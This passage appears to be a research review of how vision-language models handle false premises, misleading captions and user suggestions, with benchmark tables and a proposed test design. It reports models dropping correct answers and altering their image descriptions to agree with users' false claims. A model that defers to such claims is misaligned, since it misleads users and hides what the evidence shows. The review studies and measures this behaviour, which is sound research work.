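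POPE questions, such as "Is there a bottle in the image?", contain no false claim to copy. The flat POPE score shows only that these heads don't cause most POPE errors. Other parts of the model could still contribute to both POPE errors and errors caused by false premises. With the heads removed, LLaVA-OneVision also improved by more than 4 points on the neutral counting question. At the layer where its attention changed most, the share going to the image rose by 12 percentage points, compared with 5 and 4 for the other two models. Removing the heads may therefore have improved LLaVA-OneVision's use of the image more generally.

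The two findings are compatible under the additive model used for decoding, where g is the yes-minus-no margin for the neutral question and a false cue adds c. Switching off the copying heads should shrink c without changing g, so neutral accuracy stays the same. But whether a false cue succeeds depends on g + c, so a model with weak visual evidence is easier to mislead. If g = −1 for the absent cat and c = 3, doubling the visual evidence to g = −2 still leaves the wrong answer, "yes". Reducing c to 0.5 instead corrects the answer without any improvement in vision. Better perception should help somewhat, and most when the cue only slightly outweighs the image.

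Another experiment strengthens the case for separate causes. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, asked neutral questions about objects with altered colours, such as a blue banana. A model that answers "yellow" is relying on the object's usual colour rather than the image, which is also a common source of ordinary hallucination. In its final layer, LLaVA-OneVision scored the visible colour higher than the usual one for 96 per cent of the images. Yet the same model accepted 99 per cent of the false colours in the prompts described above, which were about objects from the same collection. However, the first test compared the scores of two colour words, while the second graded written descriptions.

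By contrast, the main finding of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggests a shared weakness late in processing. They measured how much each model's internal state changed between a normal image and its recoloured version. In eight of the ten models, the change was about as large when the model favoured the usual colour as when it favoured the visible one. Simple classifiers could also identify the visible colour from early layers about equally well in both groups. So even on neutral questions, a model may have the right visual information but fail to use it.

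A mitigation that fixed this late step could in principle help with misleading questions too, but results so far are modest. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added a signal to early layers, which improved use of the image by at most 3.8 percentage points and made it worse in some settings.

### False details in film clips

Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, tested whether models notice false premises even when they don't reject them. Their benchmark, IMAVB, has 500 film clips, each one to five minutes long. Each clip comes with two questions about something visible and two about something audible. In each pair, one question has a true premise (standard) and the other has a false one (misleading). They tested eight open models that accept video, sound and text, along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

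In one clip, a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt, and the question asks what colour a woman's dress is. The misleading version of the question calls the shirt blue and changes nothing else. Both versions offer four colours, one option for a wrong visual detail in the question, and one for a wrong audio detail. The correct answer to the misleading version is that a visual detail is wrong.

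The dress is still red, though, so a model that overlooks the mistake about the shirt and answers "red" has said something true about the scene. IMAVB therefore measures whether models object to an incidental false detail. Not objecting is a milder failure than inventing a colour for an absent cat.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns show how accurately a linear probe, explained below, distinguished misleading questions from standard ones using the model's internal state.

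| Model | Standard, visual | Misleading, visual | Standard, audio | Misleading, audio | Probe, visual | Probe, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.0 | 6.8 | 71.6 | 0.0 | 82.8 | 69.6 |
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 6.6 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 16.0 | 69.0 | 0.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 9.0 | 54.2 | 6.6 | 81.2 | 70.3 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 74.8 | 9.0 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 66.9 |
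| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.0 | 13.8 | 66.8 | 0.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 | 16.2 | 66.6 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 72.8 | 46.6 | 23.6 | 83.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 94.0 | 53.8 | 48.6 | – | – |

Seven of the open models answered most standard questions correctly but rarely rejected a false premise, and four of them never rejected a false audio premise. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected many more false premises, but they also rejected true ones and so did worse on standard questions. When the answer options were in random order, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell to 43.5 per cent on misleading visual questions and rose to 52.6 per cent on standard ones, so much of its tendency to reject premises depended on the options' positions. Gemini's results hardly changed.

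### How much do the models notice?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes while producing an answer. If the probe can separate misleading questions from standard ones, the states contain information that distinguishes them. Nguyen and colleagues call their finding a gap between representation and action, and OLA and Qwen3-Omni illustrate it. The visual probe was about equally accurate for both models (82.8 per cent for OLA and 83.4 per cent for Qwen3-Omni). But OLA rejected 7 per cent of the false visual premises and Qwen3-Omni rejected 73 per cent, a difference that the contents of their hidden states do not account for.

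The probe accuracies overstate how much the models detect from the clips. A language model wrote the questions, and the false versions have recognisable wording. A classifier that used only the words of the question was right 73.4 per cent of the time for visual premises and 71.4 per cent for audio ones. For audio, only Baichuan-Omni's probe did better than that. After Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove the information that came from the wording, the visual probes for the other seven models were still 76.7 to 80.7 per cent accurate, 3 to 7 points above the words-only classifier. That is reasonable evidence that the models detect some visual conflicts, but the audio result could come entirely from the wording.

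Baichuan-Omni's nearly perfect probe scores are probably an artefact. They come from the second layer, and the paper attributes them to raw output from the vision and audio encoders. But both versions of a question use the same clip, so a probe couldn't use raw video or sound to distinguish them.

The models also did badly in a variant that only asked them whether the visual or audio description in the question was accurate. On average, the eight open models accepted 82 per cent of the accurate visual descriptions and rejected 25 per cent of the inaccurate ones. The average of the two is 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. For audio it was 52 per cent. If the models had clearly detected the conflict but been reluctant to mention it, they should have done better when asked directly. These results also mean that the two-stage procedure discussed for rewriting, which checks a premise before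 answering, would often fail at the first stage on questions like these.

Nguyen and colleagues also converted the hidden states at each layer into answer probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. In OLA, the correct option reached an average probability of about 0.70 on standard visual questions but only 0.12 on misleading ones, even at the best layer. So OLA doesn't seem to compute a rejection at one layer and suppress it at a later one. Some sign of the conflict is present in the model, but it never leads to an objection.

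*Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using chest X-rays paired with medical reports that sometimes contradicted them. Four open models had to state whether the X-ray supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. None of the models reported a contradiction. Given one matching and one mismatched pair, a probe picked out the mismatched one only about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

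They then tested whether one model, InternVL2-8B, was detecting mismatches without reporting them. When they strengthened the internal signal associated with a mismatch, the model did not report a contradiction at any strength tested, but its "inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5 to 16.9 per cent. When the researchers removed the "inconclusive" option, the model reported a contradiction in at most 3.0 per cent of mismatched pairs, compared with 1.3 per cent of matching ones. They infer that the model was uncertain rather than failing to report mismatches it had detected. They did not check whether it could tell a normal X-ray from an abnormal one without a report, so it may also have been unable to read the images.

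### Clearer evidence and unvoiced conflicts

One test in IMAVB comes close to improving perception alone. It cuts each clip down to the few seconds that contain the evidence, leaving less irrelevant material to search through. IMAVB also tests a warning that the premise might be wrong and an instruction to check it step by step. The table gives averages over the eight open models, calculated from the individual results.

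| Condition | Standard, visual | Misleading, visual | Standard, audio | Misleading, audio | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full clip, ordinary prompt | 64.8 | 18.8 | 64.4 | 3.9 | 38.0 |
| Only the relevant seconds | 70.6 | 20.8 | 66.2 | 5.6 | 40.8 |
| Full clip, warning | 61.7 | 27.6 | 62.4 | 9.0 | 40.1 |
| Full clip, step-by-step check | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.5 | 26.1 | 38.0 |

With shorter clips, accuracy rose by 5.8 points on standard visual questions and by 2.0 points on misleading ones. The recovered share was only about 4 per cent. MiniCPM-o gained the most on standard visual questions, rising from 56.6 to 77.2 per cent, but it fell from 9.0 to 5.4 per cent on misleading ones. These results are direct evidence that making the relevant material easier to find can improve ordinary answers without making a model much more likely to object to a false premise. However, shortening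 a clip is not a hallucination mitigation, and it can't help with details a model can't make out.

The step-by-step check made the models object much more often, but they rejected so many true premises that the overall average stayed at 38.0. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on standard visual questions fell from 64.4 to 9.4 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate from a model's hidden state whether a question was misleading, and used the estimate to raise the scores of the two rejection options. Average accuracy rose from about 11 to 54 per cent on misleading questions but fell from about 65 to 52 per cent on standard ones. The balanced average rose by 15.0 points, or by 9.9 when they limited the loss on standard questions to 3 points.

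The researchers take this as evidence that the models' own signal of a conflict is strong enough to change their answers. But the network used hidden states that still contained clues from the questions' wording. For seven of the eight models, it identified misleading questions with 70 to 72 per cent accuracy, about the same as the classifier that saw only the words. Much of the gain could therefore come from recognising how the misleading questions were written. Testing on questions from another source would help to settle this, but the researchers report no such test.

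The chains of thought that Wang and colleagues published for *PVFH-Bench* show that failing to notice a false premise and failing to reject one may need different mitigations. In the newspaper example, the model's reasoning treated the newspaper as the magazine, a mistake that better perception might prevent. Better perception would not have helped in the licence plate example, because the model had already noticed that the plate was missing but did not reject the premise. Training that rewards a model for disputing false premises might help there.

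Larger models are not necessarily better at rejecting a false premise once they have noticed it. In Hong and Quan's black-image test, models completely failed to register the missing image in only 5.6 per cent of the pairs of model and question. Much more often, they registered that it was missing but made up an answer anyway. The rate of such answers rose with model size, from 25.5 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1 per cent in the 72-billion one, and from 34.3 to 48.0 per cent between the small and large versions of Llama-3.2-Vision.

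The newer Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93 to 98 per cent of cases, so the problem is not inevitable. But the family's results on *PVFH-Bench* showed that recognising a blank image did not protect it from subtler false premises.

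## False accompanying text and newer models

A false claim can also reach a model through a caption, a retrieved passage or an image's metadata, even when the user's question is neutral. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested this kind of misleading input on six models from 2025 and early 2026. One of their methods withholds the text until the model has described the image.

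### How a false document differs from a false premise

A false caption is separate from the user's question, so a developer can remove or delay the caption without changing what the user asked. If the question itself contains the false premise, as in "What colour is the cat?" when there is no cat, the only proper answer is to dispute the premise.

Ignoring documents does more harm than ignoring opinions, however, because captions and retrieved passages often supply facts that an image can't show, such as a person's name or the date of a photograph. A model that discarded all accompanying text would resist every false statement in it but also lose this information.

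The cause of the error may differ too. Training that rewards agreement with users gives a model no obvious reason to agree with a caption that nobody has endorsed. Lai and Huang suggest, but did not test, that some models treat an added sentence almost as an instruction. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the sentence appears beside the question under the label "Context", with no sign of who wrote it. They did not also present the same sentence as a user's opinion.

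### Odd images with misleading descriptions

Half of the 998 test cases use images from WHOOPS!, a collection of AI-generated scenes that defy common sense, such as ice cream in a microwave. The other 499 use ordinary ImageNet images. For each odd image, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, a reference answer and three sentences of accompanying text: one true, one false and one irrelevant. The false sentence describes what people would normally expect, such as sugar when the image shows salt going into coffee. The ordinary images have questions and texts of the same kind.

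Lai and Huang gave the models the false text with several prompts. The ordinary prompt already tells the model to prioritize the image if the two conflict. A stronger version warns that the text may be wrong and asks for a direct answer about this particular image. The chain-of-thought prompt also warns about the text, then tells the model to check the image and compare the two step by step.

The staged method, which they call System-2 Visual Arbitration, uses two separate calls to the model:

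1. The model receives the image and the question, but not the text. It describes what it sees and rates its confidence from 0 to 1.
2. In a new call, the model receives the question, the description, the confidence rating and the text, but not the image. The prompt tells it to trust the description if confidence is above 0.7 and the text contradicts it. It may rely on the text if confidence is below 0.4 or the description reports that the relevant detail isn't visible. The prompt also asks for an answer about this image rather than about what is typical.

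A control version of the staged method shows the text in both calls. The table gives percentage accuracy on the odd images. Every column except "No text" uses false text. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and gave half marks for refusals and expressions of uncertainty.

| Model | No text | Ordinary prompt | Chain of thought | Stronger instruction | Staged, text in both calls | Staged, text withheld at first |
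|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 48.1 | 50.5 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 65.1 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 55.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 55.5 | 76.0 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 39.5 | 68.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 |

#### Questions about what is usual

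GPT-5.1 was the only model that did worse with false text than with no text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 8.6 to 52.3 per cent, even though the added sentence supported the wrong answer.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. Many of them ask what is usual rather than what is in the picture. In the ice cream example, the question is what food people usually heat in a microwave, and "leftovers" is marked wrong. A model can therefore lose marks by taking the question literally, without hallucinating anything. The prompt for the condition without text doesn't correct that reading. When false text is added, it conflicts with the image, and the model is told to side with the image. This may show the model that the question is about this particular scene.

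The results with true text fit this explanation. Under the same ordinary prompt, five of the six models scored lower with a true sentence than with a false one. Gemini, for example, scored 44.1 per cent with true text and 66.7 per cent with false text. A true sentence doesn't conflict with the image, so the instruction about conflicts has no effect. Lai and Huang instead describe "true-text interference" in three of the models, which were 8 to 14 points less accurate with true text than with no text. They acknowledge that nobody has separately checked whether the true sentences are accurate.

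The same problem affects their measure of how often models follow the text. GPT-5.1's answers matched the false sentence in 92.0 per cent of cases, but that sentence supports the answer that common sense already suggests, and GPT-5.1 was usually wrong even without it. The 18-point drop in GPT-5.1's score when the false text was added is a better measure of the text's effect.

Ordinary images provide cleaner evidence because the usual answer is also the correct one. On these, false text lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 64.0 to 39.1 per cent, despite the instruction to put the image first. Milder versions of the false sentence had almost no effect: accuracy was 64.1 per cent with hedged wording, such as "The scene resembles", and 62.5 per cent with a short claim that left out identifying details. The original sentences were longer, more specific and more direct about what the image showed. Because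 these differences occurred together, the experiment can't show which of them lowered accuracy.

#### Reasoning compared with a short instruction

Chain of thought raised the scores of GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Thinking and Claude but lowered those of the other three models. Gemini fell from 66.7 to 46.2 per cent and Qwen3-Instruct from 77.8 to 55.5. The stronger instruction is a closer comparison because, like the chain-of-thought prompt, it includes a warning that the text may be wrong. Chain of thought scored 2 to 35 points lower than that instruction on all six models. Model weakness therefore does not seem to fully explain the mixed results of step-by-step prompts on older models.

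Lai and Huang suggest that free reasoning lets a model rationalise the text. Another possible cause is that they limited free-reasoning replies to 1,024 tokens, half the allowance for the staged method, which may have cut some off before the model reached an answer. They do not report how often this happened.

#### Where the staged method's gain comes from

Staging raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 7.9 to 84.2 per cent, a gain of 76 points. The control with text in both calls achieved 56 of those points, so most of the gain did not depend on withholding the text. Withholding it raised accuracy by 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and by 3.5 to 8.2 for four other models, but lowered Kimi's by 5.2. GPT-5.1's 20.5 points may not come entirely from timing, because the control's description prompt also encourages the model to use the text to identify objects.

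Further tests on GPT-5.1 suggest that explicit instructions matter a great deal. Three prompts that neither warned about the text nor asked for an answer based on the image scored 7.9, 11.8 and 24.5 per cent, while every prompt that did either scored at least 43.9 per cent. The prompt that scored 11.8 per cent also used two calls and a description of the image, but told the model to use its best judgement about conflicts. The best single-call prompt scored 73.5 per cent without hiding any of the input. It asked the model to list the visual evidence and the text's claims separately, state whether they conflicted, and then answer.

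Much of the staged method's gain also appears when the text isn't misleading. On odd images, staging raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 76.3 points with false text, 61.5 with true text and 49.5 with irrelevant text. Claude gained more with irrelevant text (33.9 points) than with false text (27.6). Resistance to false claims can't explain the gains with irrelevant text. Those gains could come from asking more clearly for an answer about the image shown.

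With staging, models also make little use of accurate text. GPT-5.1 scored 79.4 per cent with staging and true text, slightly less than with staging and false text, even though the true text describes the odd scene and should have helped. The other models' staged scores were also lower with true text than with false text, except for Qwen3-Instruct, whose two scores were half a point apart. This resembles a result from Dang and colleagues, whose models learned to disregard both true and false hints after training on false ones.

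The method lowered Qwen3-Instruct's accuracy from 77.8 to 68.0 per cent, partly because the model's descriptions were imprecise. The model identified a cricket correctly without staging but answered "grasshopper or katydid" with it. The second call doesn't include the image, so the model can't correct such a mistake by checking the image again.

Staging would probably help less with false presuppositions. The first call includes the question because the question determines which details the model should describe. "What colour is the cat?" would therefore bring the false claim into the description. Someone would have to rewrite the question first, which raises the difficulties already described.

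### False text from a different model

Lai and Huang checked whether their results depended on Gemini's writing. They had GPT-4o write new text for 100 of the odd images and kept the images and reference answers the same. The table shows percentage accuracy with the new text.

| Model | True text, ordinary prompt | False text, ordinary prompt | False text, stronger instruction | False text, staged |
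|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93 | 68 | 84 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 89 | 80 | 85 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 87 | 84 | 78 | 68 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87 | 88 | 83 | 72 |

GPT-5.1 scored 68 per cent with the ordinary prompt and false text, compared with 7.9 per cent on the full set. Staging now raised its score by only 17 points, and the stronger instruction did almost as well. For the other three models, the ordinary prompt worked best. Staging lowered the scores of Qwen3-Instruct and Kimi by 16 points each and Gemini's by 4, though a difference of 4 points on 100 images could be chance.

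A change in the false sentences can't account for all of this, because GPT-5.1's accuracy with true text also rose, from 17.8 to 93 per cent. Kimi's image descriptions, which it wrote without access to any text, scored 59.0 per cent when graded directly as answers, up from 32.5. The questions or the selection of images must also have differed. Lai and Huang don't say whether GPT-4o rewrote the questions.

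This sensitivity rules out any general claim that GPT-5.1 relies on captions more than images, or that staging is the best defence. The 7.9 per cent figure comes from one model tested with one generator's questions and sentences. Changing the generator altered the ranking of the methods as well as their scores, so even a claim that one method beats another needs support from more than one source of text. Lai and Huang therefore advise developers to compare prompts on their own model, using a small sample of the type of document they work with.

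They did not test visual contrastive decoding. Its two runs would both include the false caption, just as they both include a leading cue.

### Suggestions that enter the reasoning

None of the results in this section comes from a developer's system card, and none covers the leading models of autumn 2026, so how those models handle false visual premises remains an open question. The most recent models tested are the five in *Talked Out of the Truth*, which include Grok-4.2-Reasoning, Mistral-Small-4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the smaller GPT and Gemini models mentioned earlier.

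The experiment used 462 questions: 62 about the time on a clock, 150 yes-or-no questions about pathology images, 150 mathematical problems with figures, and 100 questions about racial and ethnic stereotypes. The researchers took the questions that each model had first answered correctly and added a wrong answer to them, in one of five wordings. The table shows averages across the five models.

| Added wording | Correct answers lost (%) |
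|---|---|
| "The answer is …" | 57.9 |
| "As an expert in this field, I can confirm …" | 45.1 |
| "Everyone I have consulted agrees …" | 39.8 |
| "I believe the correct answer is …" | 30.2 |
| "I am absolutely convinced …" | 24.0 |

The bare statement did the most damage, although it offers no reason and expresses no feeling. When the researchers tried three paraphrases of each wording, the bare statement and the claim of expertise were still the most damaging on average, but the order of the others was less certain. This complicates the earlier suggestion by Zhao and colleagues that a stronger tone makes some models more sycophantic. It also gives some reason to worry about captions, since a sentence in a caption is usually an unattributed statement of fact, but the experiment did not test captions.

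The false answer usually affected the reasoning as well as the final reply. On the clock questions, when a model's reasoning shifted toward the false answer, the shift nearly always began in its description of the image, where it reported the hands in different positions than it had without pressure. On the stereotype questions, the shift more often began with an explicit reference to the user's claim. These locations are approximate because the human annotators showed only fair to moderate agreement about where the shift began.

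If a suggestion can alter what a model reports seeing, it makes sense to get the description first, but an earlier answer does not always protect the model. In a further test, each model first answered without pressure and then received the wrong answer as a second message, with its own correct reasoning still in the conversation. Averaged over the five wordings, the share of correct answers lost fell from 37 to 11 per cent for Grok and from 60 to 54 for Mistral. It hardly changed for GPT-5.4-Mini, and it rose from 17 to 24 per cent for Gemini and from 40 to 51 for Claude. Unlike Lai and Huang's second call, these models had no explicit rule for preferring the earlier description.

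Restoring a model's original reasoning recovered most answers to the mathematical problems but only 31.4 per cent of those to questions about pathology images. Questions about objects are more like the pathology questions, because a model can answer them from the image without a long calculation. Keeping the reasoning intact may therefore reduce object hallucination less than the mathematical result suggests.

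The pathology results are hard to interpret because the models answered only 53 to 66 per cent of these yes-or-no questions correctly without pressure, and guessing would get about half of them right. Many of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that changes a guess when someone offers an answer has not necessarily disregarded visual evidence, since the guess may not have been based on any.

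#### Starting again without the conversation

Another way to keep a suggestion out of the reasoning is to discard it after it arrives. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, tried this with moral judgements about images. A model first judged whether the behaviour in an image was wrong, and the user then disagreed without offering new evidence. Their method deletes the conversation, has the model judge the image again five times and takes the majority verdict if enough of the judgements agree.

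The method reduced the share of changed judgements in all six comparisons, which covered three models on two datasets. For InternVL3.5-38B, the share fell from 65.6 to 7.0 per cent on one dataset. A structured chain of thought with instructions to rely on visual evidence reduced the share in four comparisons and raised it in two, including a rise from 6.7 to 15.0 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B on one dataset.

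The measure favours deleting the conversation because it counts every changed judgement, including changes from wrong to right, and a model that never receives the disagreement is unlikely to change its judgements. The low rates show that the method blocks pressure, but it would also block valid objections. Moral judgements are also more open to dispute than the presence of an object, so the rates may not apply to object hallucination.

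### True and false hints on difficult images

*PENDULUM* includes both true and false hints, so it can show whether a model resists the false ones without also rejecting the true ones. Its 2,003 questions cover 751 images. Some images are the researchers' own photographs or come from existing collections, while others show camouflaged objects, confusing perspectives, unusual lettering or visual puzzles. People wrote the questions and the hints. For an image of a dog, the true hint is "I see a dog there" and the false one is "I see a wolf there".

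The table shows results in per cent. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the reported accuracies and rates of change, which are rounded.

| Model | Neutral | True hint | False hint | Correct answers lost to a false hint | Wrong answers corrected by a true hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73 | 81 | 73 | 7 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 82 | 67 | 11 | 45 |
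| Qwen-VL-Max | 65 | 80 | 50 | 26 | 49 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 52 | 61 | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 48 | 69 | 28 | 48 | 46 |

Gemini and Janus-Pro accepted true hints about equally often, but false hints overturned only 11 per cent of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 48 per cent of Janus-Pro's. So resisting false hints doesn't have to mean rejecting true ones, as it did for the models that Dang and colleagues trained. Gemini may not have recognised which hints were true, because a model that followed any hint when it was unsure, and none when it was sure, would produce much the same pattern. That behaviour would still be sensible from a user's point of view.

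GPT-5 may have resisted false hints less well than its reported accuracy suggests. Its reported accuracy with false hints matches its neutral accuracy to two decimal places in all six image categories, even though false hints overturned some of its correct answers. This could happen if GPT-5 corrected as many errors as it introduced in every category, but a copying mistake seems more likely. The more detailed results imply that its accuracy with false hints was at least 69 per cent. GPT-5 also graded all the answers, including its own, though its grades matched human judgement in about 99 per cent of 200 sampled cases.

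Hints had their largest effect on the puzzles, one of which asks for the number of the parking space beneath a car. Qwen-VL-Max scored 43 per cent on puzzles with neutral questions, 100 with true hints and 3 with false ones, so its answers depended almost entirely on the user's hints. Gemini scored 61, 98 and 34. On questions about lettering, where both models were already much more accurate, false hints changed their scores by no more than 2 points. This fits the counting experiments, in which models accepted false numbers more often when the objects were harder to count.

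However, difficulty alone doesn't explain every result. Llama answered only 29 per cent of the lettering questions correctly with neutral wording, and its score stayed at 29 per cent with either kind of hint.

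## How to test whether a mitigation transfers

To test transfer, a laboratory could take a mitigation tuned only on neutral questions and score it on neutral, falsely cued and truly cued versions of the same items. Existing models and images would be enough, but none of the experiments described so far does this. *VOPE* (2025) similarly tested whether mitigations designed for factual image descriptions work on tasks that require a model to imagine things. Some of the methods reduced hallucination in the descriptions, but none reduced it in the imaginative tasks.

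### One item, several wordings

The laboratory would first tune each mitigation on neutral questions and then freeze it. Tuning includes choosing the prompt wording, the contrast strength and the number of attention heads to switch off, as well as the training examples. A researcher who tries three contrast strengths on leading questions and keeps the best one has tuned the method on leading questions.

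The test images must be new to the mitigation, and the laboratory should choose them without looking at the model's answers. Dang and colleagues built MUB from questions that had already misled several of their models. This finds hard questions efficiently, but some of them probably misled the models by chance. The same models would then do a little better in a second run even without a mitigation, so a before-and-after comparison could overstate the mitigation's effect.

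Each item concerns one object in one image. For the photograph of the dog on the park bench, the wordings could be as follows.

| Wording | Absent object | Present object |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Is there a cat in the image? | Is there a dog in the image? |
| False cue added | It looks like there is one. | It looks like there isn't one. |
| True cue added | It looks like there isn't one. | It looks like there is one. |
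| Irrelevant cue added | I took this picture on a Sunday. | I took this picture on a Sunday. |

Half of the items should concern objects that are present, so that half of the false cues wrongly state that an object is absent. With the true cues included, "there is one" is right as often as it is wrong, so the cue no longer reveals the answer as it did in Zhao and colleagues' data. The irrelevant cue measures the effect of adding any sentence. If it lowers accuracy as much as the false cue does, the model is distracted by the extra sentence rather than deferring to the false claim.

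A test that uses only false statements can miss a mitigation's side effects, as *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows. Buchan added a signal to the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a text-only model, to push it from agreement towards disagreement. He then stated both sides of each topic to the model in separate conversations. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, its agreement fell by 89 per cent. But its agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by about 20 per cent. A test with only the opposite, false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model had accepted fewer than 6 per cent of them before the change. The factual part of the test covers only six topics, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

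False presuppositions and false accompanying text need separate test conditions, because a method may handle one but not the other. For accompanying text, *Words or Vision* (2025) has a suitable design that uses matching text, corrupted text that leads to a different answer, and irrelevant text. The matching text penalises models that reject all text.

Questions with presuppositions are harder to pair with neutral ones because the two usually call for different kinds of answer. A conditional question such as "If there is a cat in the image, what colour is it?" would be a closer match, because it calls for the same information without assuming that there is a cat. Each question with a false presupposition also needs a counterpart with a true one, such as a question about the colour of a dog that is in the image.

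The cues should come from more than one author, since Lai and Huang's ranking of methods changed with the model that wrote the text. They should also vary in wording. When an experiment in *Talked Out of the Truth* restored a model's original reasoning, the right answer returned in 39.6 per cent of cases where the pressure was a bare statement, and in 62 to 67 per cent with the other four wordings.

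### The difference between the two gains

Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For item i, let N₀ and N₁ be the scores on the neutral question without and with the mitigation, and let M₀ and M₁ be the scores on the misleading version. The main quantity is the misleading gain minus the neutral gain:

$$d_i = (M_{1,i} - M_{0,i}) - (N_{1,i} - N_{0,i})$$

The average of d over all items, D, is the number of points by which the mitigation narrows the gap between neutral and misleading accuracy. If a method gains 6 points on neutral questions, D is 0 when it also gains 6 on misleading questions and −6 when it gains nothing on them. A positive D can mean that the method helps more on misleading questions or that it damages neutral accuracy, so the two gains should always appear beside D.

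The misleading gain divided by the neutral gain is meant to give the share of the gain that carried over, but this ratio is useless when the neutral gain is near zero. Suppose a method truly gains 0.5 points on neutral questions and 3 on misleading ones. With 2,000 items, and with 8 per cent of the neutral answers changing between right and wrong, the measured neutral gain would usually fall between −0.7 and 1.7. If the measured misleading gain were exactly 3, the ratio could be 1.7, 30 or −4, while the difference between the gains, D, would stay between 1.3 and 3.7. The ratio also doesn't distinguish gains from losses, so a method that loses 4 points on neutral questions and 2 on misleading ones has the same ratio, 0.5, as a method that gains 4 and 2.

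D also has a weakness, because accuracy is easier to raise from some starting levels than from others. Raising the logit of the correct answer by 0.5 lifts its probability from 50 to 62 per cent, but only from 90 to 94 per cent. A method that strengthened the visual evidence equally under both wordings could therefore produce a D of 8 points without weakening the cue. With open models and yes-or-no questions, the laboratory can check for this by also comparing how much the yes-minus-no margin changes under the two wordings.

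### Three invented methods

The scores below are invented percentages of correct answers. A correct answer gives the requested detail if the question's premise is true and disputes the premise if it is false.

| Condition | No mitigation | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 80 | 86 | 86 | 80 |
| Irrelevant cue | 79 | 85 | 85 | 79 |
| False cue, object absent | 52 | 60 | 53 | 67 |
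| False cue, object present | 48 | 56 | 47 | 33 |
| True cue | 92 | 94 | 94 | 92 |
| False presupposition | 30 | 38 | 30 | 70 |
| True presupposition | 86 | 88 | 88 | 46 |

Method A transfers. It gains 6 points on neutral questions and 8 with false cues, so D is 2. It also gains 8 points on false presuppositions without rejecting more true ones. Tests on neutral questions alone would not distinguish Method B from Method A, because both gain 6 points. With false cues, however, Method B gains nothing on average, so its D is −6.

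Method C only makes the model reject more often. With false cues, it gains 15 points when the object is absent and loses 15 when it is present, so the average doesn't change. With presuppositions, it gains 40 points on false ones and loses 40 on true ones, so its average over both kinds is 58 per cent, the same as the model scored without it. On a benchmark made up entirely of false premises, C would look far better than A and rank first.

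### How many items the test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models on the same questions. It works equally well for any quantity measured item by item, including d:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and the two z values set the risks of error. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

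Suppose the mitigation changes whether the answer is right on 15 per cent of misleading items and 8 per cent of neutral ones, and that these changes are independent. Each change is worth plus or minus 1, so when the gains are small the variance of d is about 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.23}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}000$$

items. If the changes tend to fall on the same items under both wordings, fewer will do. With a correlation of 0.3, the number is about 1,400. In Miller's own example, a 3-point difference between two models needs 969 questions. Comparing two gains costs more because there are four answers to each item instead of two, and each adds noise.

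With the same rates of change, a test using MAD-Bench's 24 attribute questions could reliably detect only a difference of 27 points or more. A test of attribute hallucination would need about as many items as one of object hallucination, and AMBER's thousands of attribute questions show that enough can be written. Splitting 2,000 items by the direction of the false cue also reduces sensitivity, since a test on each half can detect only a difference of about 4.2 points or more.

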